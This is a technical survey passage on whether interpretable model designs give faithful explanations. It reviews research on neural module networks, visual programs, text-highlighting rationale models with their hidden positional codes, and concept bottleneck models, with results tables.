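Researchers on question answering also use the term "reasoning shortcut", but they mean that a model skips an intermediate step. For example, a model asked which city in the Orange Free State the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born in may answer "Bloemfontein" without identifying Tolkien, because the text mentions that city alongside the Orange Free State. The car's network does carry out the intermediate step, but produces the wrong output for it.

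## Neural module networks: whether modules do what their names say

The driving system has one learned network followed by a fixed rule. A neural module network has several learned modules, each named after the step it should perform, and arranges them differently for each question. Researchers introduced the design in the mid-2010s to answer questions about pictures. Large pretrained models have since taken over that task, but module networks are still worth studying because researchers have checked the messages between modules against human labels.

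### From a sentence to a program

*Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021) describes how the first neural module network handled the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" One module highlighted the circles, another moved the highlight to the area above them, and a third highlighted red shapes. A fourth kept the overlap between the two highlights, and a fifth converted it into a yes or no. Fixed grammatical rules determined this sequence. The system also blended in the answer of a separate network that received only the question, so the modules never accounted for the whole answer. A common failure was a plausible answer unrelated to the picture.

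Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, studied a later version that decides whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. The sentence "All the dogs are black" becomes this program:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

A detector first proposes 36 boxes per image that may contain objects. The `find` module gives each box a probability that it shows a dog. The `filter` module multiplies these probabilities by its own estimates of whether each box shows something black. The list of probabilities is the message, and anyone can read it by looking at the boxes. With made-up numbers, the messages for a simple picture might look like this:

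| Box | After `find[dogs]` | After `filter[black]` |
|---|---|---|
| Black dog | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| White dog | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Black ball | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Adding up each column gives about 2 dogs and 1 black dog. The `equal` module has nothing to learn. It treats each count as uncertain and computes the probability that the two counts, $a$ and $b$, are the same:

$$\sum_k \Pr[a = k]\,\Pr[b = k].$$

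Here that probability is low, so the network answers "false".

The program looks like an explanation because a person could read it, look at the photographs and predict every message as well as the answer. That would satisfy the definition of composability if each module did what its name describes, but end-task training doesn't ensure this. For the sentence "There is one black dog", `find[dogs]` could select only the black dogs and `filter[black]` could let everything through, yet the count would still be right. This is a reasoning shortcut spread over two modules. In one of Subramanian and colleagues' examples, the network correctly judged "All the dogs are black" to be false even though `find` had missed one of the two dogs.

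### Comparing the modules with human labels

Subramanian and colleagues introduced the term "module-wise faithfulness" for how well each module has learned its intended operation, judged by whether its outputs match what a person would expect. Researchers disagree about whether "faithful" should mean this, but the measure directly tests whether the modules' names describe them correctly. Subramanian and colleagues always supplied the correct program when measuring faithfulness, so that mistakes in the programs would not affect the scores.

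Annotators drew the boxes that each module should select for 536 image examples. A module counted as selecting a box if it assigned that box a probability above 0.5, and a selected box counted as correct if it overlapped enough with one the annotators had drawn. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the annotators' boxes that the module found. The faithfulness score, F1, combines the two and is high only if both are high. The best attainable score was 0.89 because the detector didn't always propose a suitable box.

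| Network | Accuracy of answers | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | n/a |
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that only sums | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counter with few parameters | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Same, each module sees only its own words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Same, modules pretrained on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The network with the flexible counter was almost as accurate as one without modules, but the messages its modules passed bore little relation to the modules' names. Precision and recall both averaged 0.39, but F1 averaged only 0.11, so the two must rarely have been high on the same example. One would expect this from modules that select either nearly everything or nearly nothing.

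The best variant lost 2.5 points of accuracy and reached about half the attainable score, so someone who trusted the names would still often mispredict the messages. The average score of `find` also varied by object, from 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the data, to 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. A single description of `find` can therefore be fairly accurate for one word and nearly worthless for another.

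The exact figures depend on the averaging method and on how strictly boxes must match. The best variant scored higher than the network with the flexible counter under all three alternative scoring methods, with scores ranging from 0.38 to 0.62 compared with 0.11 to 0.39.

The researchers also tested a network that answers questions about written passages, using 215 questions for which annotators had marked the words each module should select. If a module spreads its attention over the passage and $p_j$ is the share on word $j$, its score is

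$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j \in s_i} p_j,$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_N$ are the correct stretches of text. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a module that puts a tenth of its attention on the only correct stretch scores 2.3. When there are several correct stretches, even a perfect module can't reach zero, because it has to divide its attention among them. With three, the minimum is about 3.3.

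| Text network | Quality of answers (F1) | Faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No program labels, with bypass module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No program labels, without bypass module | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Some program labels | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Same, without sorting and comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| Same, with supervised module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |

The network trained with program labels but no supervision of its modules' outputs gave better answers than either network trained without program labels, yet it had the worst faithfulness score. Labels giving the correct sequence of steps evidently did not make the modules carry out those steps.

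### Why modules depart from their names

The flexible counter received the probabilities and also the visual features of the boxes, which are lists of numbers describing what each box looks like. It could therefore learn to recognise and count the objects itself, without relying on the other modules. In one example, it correctly counted three objects although `find` had given most boxes meaningless probabilities. A person could read the probabilities but could not predict the counter's output from them, because they were only part of its input.

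The remedy is a more constrained counter. The simplest one only adds up the probabilities, so the count can be right only if the probabilities are. The image-addition experiments relied on the same principle. But a plain sum counts an object twice if two boxes overlap, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. A third counter, with fewer than 300 learned parameters, handles overlaps and uncertain boxes without using the visual features. It was as faithful as the plain sum and slightly more accurate.

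Another problem is that modern language networks adjust the representation of each word to the rest of the sentence. In "red car", the representation of "car" may already contain "red", so `find[car]` may select only the red cars, and `filter[red]` then has no effect. In one example, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because the sentence also contained the word "eating" and the module was in effect searching for eating llamas. Blanking out all words except those meant for the module fixed this example and raised average faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.33, but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

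Modules also stop matching their names when the program has no module for a necessary step. If a question asks for the longest touchdown in a football report, the intended program finds all the touchdowns and passes them to a module that picks the largest number. Without that second module, `find[touchdown]` has to pick out the longest one. The remedy is to provide a module for every basic step, but the evidence that this helps is weaker than Subramanian and colleagues suggest. They report that faithfulness worsened to 8.4 when they removed the sorting and comparison modules. That is worse than the 6.5 of the network with supervised outputs but better than the 11.2 of the network without them, and the published results don't show which comparison is fair.

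Finally, the text network had a bypass module, which extracts an answer directly from the passage. It helps with questions that can't be expressed using the other modules. But whenever the program uses it, the other modules learn nothing from that question, and the shared layers beneath them learn to do reasoning that the modules' outputs don't show. Removing the bypass module improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but lowered answer quality by 2.7 points.

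A more direct remedy is to train the modules on what they should output. For images, the researchers first trained `find` and `filter` on labelled boxes from another dataset, which raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 without reducing accuracy. For text, they used simple heuristics to guess which numbers and dates certain modules should select. This lowered the overall score from 11.2 to 6.5, where lower is better, and slightly improved the answers. It also helped modules that received no such labels, such as `find`, whose score fell from 13.7 to 7.6.

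Another option is to write most of the modules in ordinary code instead of training them. Berlot-Attwell describes one such system, the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, in which the network learns only to recognise properties such as colours and shapes. The coded modules are certain to match their names, but people have to write any new operation by hand.

### Whether faithful modules work better on new questions

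If modules perform the operations they are named for, they should still work when a new question puts them in a new order. Subramanian and colleagues trained networks for images on short programs and tested them on longer ones, and ran two similar tests with new combinations of modules. The more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

On text, they trained the network on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested it on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules' outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. But the supervision also taught the network more about where the relevant numbers are, so faithfulness may not account for all of the gain.

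Rearranging modules can also test their meanings without labelling messages, much like replacing the lookup table in Jacovi and colleagues' digit experiment. Berlot-Attwell reports such a test, in which researchers asked networks new kinds of questions about familiar scenes of coloured shapes. One module network failed even when given the correct programs, which suggests that its modules worked only in the arrangements they had learned. A redesigned network that passed shorter messages did nearly perfectly with correct programs on all but one family of questions. But the redesign also changed several other things, including giving every module access to the image, so it isn't clear that the shorter messages caused the improvement.

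### The claims for Transparency by Design

The strongest claims for module networks concern a model from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, described in *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018). The paper cites Lipton's observation that people rarely define transparency, then defines a module's output as interpretable if it visually highlights the correct regions of the image. Most of the model's modules exchange only a mask, which assigns each point in the image a value between 0 and 1. Mascharka and colleagues trained the model with the correct programs and tested it on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about computer-generated scenes with spheres, cubes and cylinders.

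The first version answered 98.7% of test questions correctly, but its attention masks had a precision of only 0.41. Most of the error was faint attention to the background, which later modules ignored, so training on the final answers did not penalize it. When the researchers added a small penalty for unnecessary attention, precision rose to 0.90 and accuracy fell slightly to 98.5%. Sharper image features then raised precision to 0.98 and accuracy to 99.1%. Answer accuracy was therefore a very poor measure of mask quality.

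MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Interpretable Neural Networks for Visual Reasoning* (2021) claims that the network "shows its thinking" and that a user can understand and verify each step. This is a fair description of the steps that produce masks. But the modules that read off a property, count objects or compare two properties output long lists of numbers, which a final learned classifier turns into the answer. Mascharka and colleagues acknowledge that these outputs are hard to visualise, but don't consider this a problem because a step such as "what shape" doesn't correspond to any region of the image. Yet every answer passes through at least one such step, so a person can check which parts of the image the network attended to, but not how it got from them to an answer such as "cylinder".

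Good masks in familiar scenes also don't guarantee good masks elsewhere. In another test, all the cubes in training were grey, blue, brown or yellow and all the cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan. When the test scenes swapped the two sets of colours, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 75.4%. The network's chance of identifying an object's shape dropped from 0.90 to 0.22, while its chance of identifying the colour dropped only from 0.91 to 0.84. The module for cubes missed a cyan cube and put some attention on a brown cylinder. It had learned something closer to "cube in a familiar colour", which is impossible to tell apart from "cube" in the original scenes. The masks let the researchers locate the problem quickly, and further training on a small number of scenes with the new colours largely corrected it.

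### Whether people understand the modules' outputs

In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) pointed out that earlier researchers had called module networks interpretable without testing this on people. They compared their module network with MAC, which also works in steps and highlights words and image regions at each one, but has no named modules. They trained two versions of their network, one that learned to imitate programs written by experts and one that learned its own.

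In the first test, people saw the highlighted words and regions for each step, and the answer, and rated how clearly they understood what the network was doing, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the second, they saw the steps without the answer and judged whether the network would get the question right. The network was right in exactly half of the cases, so guessing would score 50%.

| Network | Clarity | Failures detected correctly | Accuracy of answers |
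|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, expert programs | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Modules, own programs | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC, no modules | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

People found the modules much clearer, but with the network they rated clearest, they did not detect failures reliably better than chance. They reliably beat chance only with the version that had worked out its own programs, and the margins of error are too wide to establish that this version was better than MAC. The width of those margins suggests about 200 judgments per network. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network trained on expert programs learned to display intuitive steps that differed from how it actually solved the problem.

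The study supports the claim that named modules make a network seem clearer, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that people can use the steps to predict what the network will do. The definition of composability requires people to predict the answer itself, which is a different task from judging whether the answer will be right.

### Programs that call pretrained vision models

In 2023, researchers began to have large language models write the programs. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) describes two of the best-known systems. VisProg translates an instruction into a program of vision modules, and ViperGPT writes Python code that calls vision and language models. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains how a VisProg program runs. One command uses a detector to locate a named object, such as a sign, and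 another crops the image to that object. A further command sends a simple question about the cropped image to a visual question-answering model. Ordinary logic then combines the answers.

These systems avoid most of the problems that Subramanian and colleagues found. Before any program called the detector, developers had trained it to locate objects, so it could not adapt to the modules around it. The messages can still mislead if the program is wrong or a vision model returns the wrong result.

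Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, checked whether programs that gave correct answers were themselves correct. Two experienced programmers graded 100 programs, written by a small language model, that had correctly answered questions about photographs. They judged 77 fully correct, 9 partly correct and 14 incorrect, including 4 that had nothing to do with the question. The paper's abstract reports that 33% were incorrect, but the detailed grades support at most 23%, even counting the partly correct programs as incorrect. The graders often disagreed about the exact grade.

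To fix this, the researchers generated test pictures with expected answers, ran five candidate programs on them and kept the one that passed the most tests. This raised the share of fully correct programs to 86%, although annotators found that only 75% of the pictures matched their expected answers. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so incorrect programs are probably less common now.

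A correct program doesn't help if the vision models misread the picture. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) gave ViperGPT three tasks with simple rules: adding two handwritten numbers, computing the exclusive-or of handwritten zeros and ones, and checking whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. They increased the number of digits or objects from three to seven.

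| Task | Three | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 19.7% | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| Exclusive-or | 85.7% | 45.4% | 42.7% |
| Same shape, same colour | 96.6% | 91.2% | 84.7% |

All the programs were logically correct. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to the vision models, since the detector worked well on the coloured shapes but often missed handwritten digits. Someone who read the addition program and looked at the picture would predict the correct sum, but in the hardest version the system almost always gave a different answer. To predict that answer, they would need to see which digits the vision models had output.

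The same paper also shows that when a rule tolerates errors, the final answer can be right even if the messages between modules are wrong. In the paper's own system, a model with 7 billion parameters names the objects and a fixed logical circuit applies the rule. With seven coloured shapes, the model's accuracy in naming the objects was 62.4%, but 92.2% of the final answers were right, because a misread colour often doesn't affect whether the rule holds. On the addition task, where nearly every misread digit changes the sum, the two figures were the same. Training the model on labelled objects raised its accuracy on the shapes to 85.8%, and larger models also recognised objects better, so these errors should become less common too.

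A readable format is easier to achieve than accurate content. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) reports that one model always produced lists of objects that the program could process, while another sometimes repeated items endlessly without closing the list. The system repairs such lists automatically, but they may still include objects that aren't in the picture.

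Researchers now often evaluate the two kinds of error separately. *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) uses test cases to check a program's logic and has a separate check for what the vision models return. *Vis2State* (2026) applies a similar distinction to a current model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model inspects the image, writes an explicit description of the problem and runs a program on that description. This method was more accurate than inspection or programs alone on all four sets of visual puzzles. In an analysis of 1,709 questions, the method corrected 55.4% of the perception errors that the model made when it answered without tools, and 50.8% of the errors in formulating or solving the problem.

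Developers can also bring back the old problem by training these systems on final answers. Wan and colleagues found that the vision models caused most of VisProg's errors and trained them without any labels for the intermediate steps. Their method computes the probability of an answer $a$ to one of the simple questions by considering every box the detector might choose:

$$p(a) = \sum_k p(a \mid \text{box}_k)\, p(\text{box}_k).$$

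This raised accuracy from 51.0% to 54.7% on one set of questions and from 73.6% to 81.2% on another. But the training favours any box that makes the right answer more likely, whether or not it contains the named object. For example, if the question is whether a sign is red and the right answer is "yes", a box around a red car would also make that answer more likely.

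## Text-highlighting models, and two meanings of a faithful explanation

When VisProg crops a picture to one box, the next model can't see the rest. Select-predict models limit what the next model sees in the same way, but with text. One network, the selector, marks some words in a document, and a second network, the predictor, classifies the document from the marked words alone. If the selector marks "dull" and "far too long" in a film review and the predictor answers "unfavourable", those words appear to explain the answer.

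In symbols, the model computes

$$m(x) = m_p\big(m_s(x) \odot x\big),$$

where $x$ is the text. The selector $m_s$ produces a highlight, which is a list with a 1 for each word to keep and a 0 for each word to remove. The symbol $\odot$ stands for blanking out the words marked 0, and the predictor $m_p$ receives what remains.

Tao Lei and colleagues introduced this design in 2016, and researchers still build on it. Its main attraction is that the highlighted text is provably the predictor's only input. The network in the WordNet example could look up one word and base its answer on another, but a predictor can't use a word it never receives. According to *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), this ensures that the selected words "were responsible for the classification". *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) also presents it as a guarantee of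 faithfulness.

Such a guarantee would let a developer tell whether the model had used the wrong part of a text or had made a wrong prediction from the right part. It would also let someone disputing a decision point to a passage that the model had not used.

But the guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector reads the whole text, and developers usually train both networks together on the final answer, without labels for which words to highlight. *Learn from A Rationalist* calls this a "chicken and egg" problem, because the selector depends on the predictor to learn which words matter, while the predictor can learn only from the words it receives. This training doesn't require the two networks to use the highlight as a reader would.

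### Signals in the pattern of marks

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe how the highlighted text can be the predictor's only input and still explain nothing. Suppose the selector predicts the class, then marks words near the beginning of the text for one class and near the end for the other. The predictor can get the class from the positions of the marked words and ignore the words themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. There are about 17 trillion ways to mark 10 words out of 100, and such a code needs only one pattern per class.

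In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example with handwritten digits. The selector passed on a single pixel of each image, and the predictor classified the digit with 96% accuracy. The brightness of one pixel can't identify a digit that reliably, but its location can if the selector has already recognised the digit. They also proved that the best solution under the training objective never selects more than one feature if the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises every extra feature.

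To look for such signals in text, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict a model's decision from the pattern of marks, without the words. The table shows this network's accuracy for Lei and colleagues' model, whose selector and predictor are trained together, and for FRESH, which trains the selector first and then the predictor.

| Dataset | Guessing | Trained together | Trained separately |
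|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 50% | 69.1% | 54.2% |
| AG News topics | 25% | 41.4% | 35.4% |
| Electronics reviews | 50% | 60.8% | 58.4% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 50% | 59.7% | 52.2% |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3% | 33.5% | 38.9% |

The patterns carried information about the decision in most cases. Separate training weakened the signal on four of the five datasets but did not remove it, and the signal was stronger on the fifth.

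Jacovi and Goldberg caution that these results don't prove that the predictor uses the signal, only that it could. The signal could also be a side effect of how the reviews are written. If unfavourable reviews tend to end with a verdict and favourable ones to begin with it, a selector that always marks the verdict will produce different patterns for the two classes. A more direct test would be to replace the marked words with neutral ones, keeping the marks in place, and check whether the prediction stays the same.

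The marked text itself can also encode the decision. In another test, Jacovi and Goldberg predicted the decision from the length of the highlight and how many capital letters, commas and other characters it contained. On IMDB, these predictions were correct 57.8% of the time for the jointly trained model, compared with 51.2% when they used the same features of the full text.

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe a case of this kind, which they admit they chose for effect. A model correctly judged whether a review was favourable about a beer's appearance, although the selector had marked only a full stop. They suggest that the selector had come to include a full stop for favourable reviews and omit it for unfavourable ones.

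They also trained a predictor on words that the selector had chosen at random. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% with the same words. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had largely memorised chance patterns in the training data. This shows how easily a predictor learns from uninformative words, but it doesn't show that the two networks had developed a code.

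For a stronger test, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker to choose words from a review that would make the predictor give the opposite answer. If the predictor has learned to answer "favourable" when given a full stop, the attacker only has to select a full stop from an unfavourable review. The attacks succeeded very often against the standard model. Some may have selected real praise, since a reviewer can dislike a beer's appearance and enjoy its taste. When the researchers also trained the predictor to favour neither answer when given the attacker's choices, the success rate fell to about 50%. The selector's choices also came closer to the words people had marked.

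### A selector that settles the answer

Even if the predictor interprets the highlighted words as a person would, the selector may already have determined the answer from something else. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed that it's so short". The selector has learned that "Iran" is a stronger sign of an unfavourable review than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". But its developers trained it to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid giving a country's name as a reason. It therefore sends "disappointed" to the predictor, which wrongly answers "unfavourable". If the film had been about Hawaii, the model would have answered "favourable".

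A made-up example shows why the predictor learns to use highlights chosen this way. Suppose 60% of reviews containing "disappointed" are unfavourable, but the selector passes the word on only after classifying a review as unfavourable, and that classification is right 90% of the time. Then 90% of the "disappointed" highlights the predictor receives come from unfavourable reviews. The word is stronger evidence in a highlight than in ordinary text because its selection also reveals the selector's classification.

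*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) turns this into a definition. A selector has no label leakage if knowing that it chose certain words gives no information about the class beyond what the words themselves give. In the example, the gap between 60% and 90% is leakage, and so is a code in the position of the marks. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) studied the same problem in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* and found evidence of it in explanations generated by large language models as well.

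A person who sees "disappointed" will correctly predict the model's answer, so the highlight passes a simple prediction test even though it omits the word that decided the outcome. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that measuring how well people predict a model may not detect this. A better test would be to change unmarked words, such as the country, and have people predict the model's answer again.

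The same thing can happen even when there is no embarrassing word to hide. In another of their examples, a long review of a book holder mentions both good and bad points, and the selector marks only "nice". Given only that word, the predictor can hardly answer anything but "favourable". Any weighing of the good and bad points must therefore have happened in the selector, which is as opaque as any other network.

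Jethani and colleagues identify a related omission in medical data. For a patient with chest pain, the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death. A selector can read the troponin level and pass on only the relevant scan. The predictor can detect which one it received, so it doesn't need the troponin level, and the highlight leaves out a measurement that mattered for every patient. They prove that joint training favours this solution if the training objective penalises extra features.

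### Remedies in training, and their limits

Jethani and colleagues' remedy is to first train the predictor on randomly chosen parts of the input, and then train a selector to work with it. Because the choice is random, the pattern of blanks carries no information about the class, so the predictor has to learn from the visible features. The team also uses a similar, independently trained network to evaluate highlights from other models. If this network can't recognise a digit from the one pixel that was enough for another predictor, the pixel's location probably encoded the class.

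This approach differs from FRESH, which trains its predictor on the selector's own highlights, so that predictor can learn from their pattern. The drawback of this approach is that its predictor must handle any subset of the input, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional feature. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, instead train both networks together but replace the removed values with random ones drawn from the data, so the predictor has no fixed blank to recognise. They found no leakage in their experiments on tables, digit images and genetic data, although their method doesn't strictly rule it out. Random replacement may help less with text, where a random word usually looks out of place.

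Neither remedy fully deals with the review of the book holder. A predictor trained on random parts of reviews would still learn that "nice" suggests a favourable review. In any mixed review, the selector can determine the predictor's answer by choosing whether to show the praise or the criticism.

Checking a finished model is difficult too. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied select-predict models for graphs, which are networks of connected items. They proved that several of these models can achieve the best possible accuracy while marking only items that occur in every input and so can't distinguish the classes. To demonstrate this on text, they represented sentences as graphs, added a comma and a full stop to each, and trained three models to mark punctuation as their explanation. Accuracy fell by at most two percentage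 points. Existing tests of faithfulness rejected 4% to 51% of the resulting explanations, depending on the test and the model, and a test they designed to detect such explanations rejected 49% to 62%. They also found that such explanations can arise without deliberate manipulation.

### An accurate account and an expected one

The full stop in the beer review is a faithful explanation in one sense, because it is exactly what the predictor received. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this sense leaves something out. Drawing on research into how people explain behaviour, they distinguish causal attribution, which describes the steps that led to a decision, from social attribution, which describes the purposes people assume lie behind those steps. People readily make such assumptions. In a 1944 psychology experiment, participants described animated shapes as though they had emotions and intentions.

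Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithful" only for an explanation that accurately describes the causal steps. They call a faithful explanation "human-aligned" if the parts also behave as people assume they do. A reader may take a highlight for a summary made before an answer is chosen, or for evidence selected afterwards to support one. Select-predict models guarantee neither. The highlight needn't be a neutral summary, because the selector may already have computed an answer, and it needn't be evidence, because the predictor's decision comes after the selection.

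The distinction helps clarify the disagreement over neural module networks. Subramanian and colleagues call a network unfaithful when `find[dogs]` doesn't find dogs. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that the program accurately describes the causal steps, meaning which modules ran and in what order. The problem is the modules' names, which lead people to expect behaviour that the modules don't have.

Both usages have merit. An accurate diagram of the steps is useful even if every name is wrong, because it shows which parts can affect which others. Judging the diagram separately from the names also distinguishes two faults with different remedies, since a wrong diagram needs redrawing, while a misnamed module needs a new name or more training. But people take `find[dogs]` to mean that the module selected dogs, not just that it ran, and that is false if the module selected llamas. Under Subramanian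 and colleagues' usage, everything a reader would take an explanation to mean must be true, which is what matters to someone who wants to predict the output. Composability requires both a correct division into parts and a correct interpretation of each part.

Their method of measurement is more open to question. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend that tests of faithfulness avoid human labels, because labels show what a model should do, and an explanation should also account for the model's mistakes. Module-wise faithfulness depends on such labels. One defense is that the score tests whether a module's name is accurate, and the labels define what a name like "dogs" means. But a module that detects dogs but misses half of them also scores badly, even though "dogs" describes it better than any other name would.

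The same essay distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, for example when a judge relies on one to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the right answers, even though the highlights don't reflect how the system reached them.

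Their warning about models called inherently interpretable also applies to select-predict models. But they don't expect any explanation to pass every test, because an explanation simplifies the model and must therefore be wrong about some inputs. They propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and kinds of input. This suits a module like `find`, which was fairly accurate for dogs and almost useless for safety pins.

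Jacovi was also first author on the 2019 paper, which claimed that complying with an interface makes a network more interpretable. A highlight meets the conditions of that argument, because people can read it and it contributes to the answer. The later paper describes Trojan explanations as the selector and predictor communicating through the "highlight interface" in an unintended way, but it doesn't cite the 2019 paper or retract its claim.

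The two positions are partly compatible. In the 2019 experiments, an ordinary program received the final message, and a fixed program that compares two numbers can't learn a code hidden in them. But an extractor could still work out the answer itself and choose a message that produces it. If it decided on "yes", it could send 9 and 1, whatever numbers the question contained.

### Predicting first and selecting afterwards

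Jacovi and Goldberg's proposed remedy, predict-select-verify, changes the order of the steps:

1. The predictor reads the full text and gives an answer.
2. The selector chooses a highlight to support that answer.
3. The predictor reads the highlight alone, and the highlight counts as valid only if the answer is the same.

The verification condition is $m_p(h \odot x) = m_p(x)$, where $m_p$ is the predictor, $x$ is the full text and $h$ is the highlight. The predictor has to work on both full and partial texts, so it is based on BERT, a language model that had already learned to fill in missing words, and was trained further on texts with random highlights.

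The selector can no longer influence the answer, because the predictor answers first. The highlight also can't reduce accuracy, as it can in select-predict models. Compared with similar models that read the full text, Lei and colleagues' model made 22% more errors on IMDB, and FRESH made 90% more on SST-2, though the loss in accuracy was small or zero on some other datasets.

However, predict-select-verify lacks the guarantee that made select-predict models attractive, which is that the answer is based only on the highlighted words. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) distinguishes sufficiency, where the highlight is enough to classify the text, from comprehensiveness, where the remaining words are not enough. Predict-select-verify checks a form of sufficiency but does not guarantee comprehensiveness.

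In the Iran example, the predictor could read the whole review and answer "unfavourable" because of "Iran". The selector could then offer "disappointed", and if the predictor gives the same answer for that word alone, the highlight passes. "Disappointed" would have been enough to produce the answer, but someone who took it for the reason would be wrong.

A highlight can be sufficient for a prediction even if removing it would not change that prediction. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", either word may be enough, so removing just one may change nothing. Similarly, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that the smallest part of a graph that fixes the class can score zero as an explanation on a measure that requires both sufficiency and necessity.

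Many highlights may pass verification, and some, such as "nice", are of little use. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore suggest asking why the model chose one class over another. In one example, BERT wrongly classified a business article about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. It classified the article correctly without the headline, but adding back "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought the error back. A developer learns more from this than from a list of supporting words, but the paper offers only examples and doesn't test whether such highlights help people predict what the model will do.

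In predict-select-verify, a single opaque network makes the whole decision, and the highlight becomes what Lipton would call a post hoc explanation, with a useful check added. The highlight no longer divides the decision into parts that a person could interpret one by one, so it doesn't make the model composable.

Recent methods face the same choice. *TEFM* (2026) looks for a small set of features that preserves an existing language model's prediction. It can't pass gradients through that model while selecting features, so it trains a small network to imitate the model, as Estimate and Replace does with an external function. Features that preserve the imitation's prediction may not preserve the original's, so the final check needs to use the original model.

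Developers can also ask a language model to quote its evidence, as *SAE-Audit* (2026) did for predictions about clinical trials. For 37% of the trial protocols, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave exactly the same probability after the researchers deleted the passages it cited. In each of these cases, the rest of the protocol may have contained the same information, or the model may never have relied on the passages. A reader can't tell which from the quotations alone.

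## Concept bottleneck models: whether extra information in the messages spoils the explanation

Developers of text-highlighting models rarely label which words to mark, so the two networks can develop a private code. A concept bottleneck model limits this because its training data label the messages as well as the answers. One network, the encoder $g$, predicts named concepts $\hat{c} = g(x)$ from the input $x$. A second network, the classifier $f$, predicts the answer $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$ from those concepts. For example, the encoder might predict whether an X-ray shows bone spurs, and the classifier might use that prediction to estimate how severe the patient's arthritis is. The true concepts and answer are $c$ and $y$.

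Training on concept labels would correct the driving network that output "red light" for pedestrians. But an encoder usually outputs a probability for each concept rather than a yes or no, and that probability can also carry other information.

### Training the encoder and the classifier

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the design on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists rely on. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 photographs of birds, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. They compared three ways to train the networks:

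- In independent training, the encoder learns from the concept labels, and the classifier learns from the true concepts. The classifier receives the encoder's predictions only after training.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the classifier then learns from the encoder's predictions.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising $L_y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_c(g(x), c)$, where $L_y$ measures errors in the answer and $L_c$ errors in the concepts. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. If it were zero, this would be end-task training.

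| Training | X-rays, average error in grade | Birds, wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The encoders got only about 3% of the bird concepts wrong.

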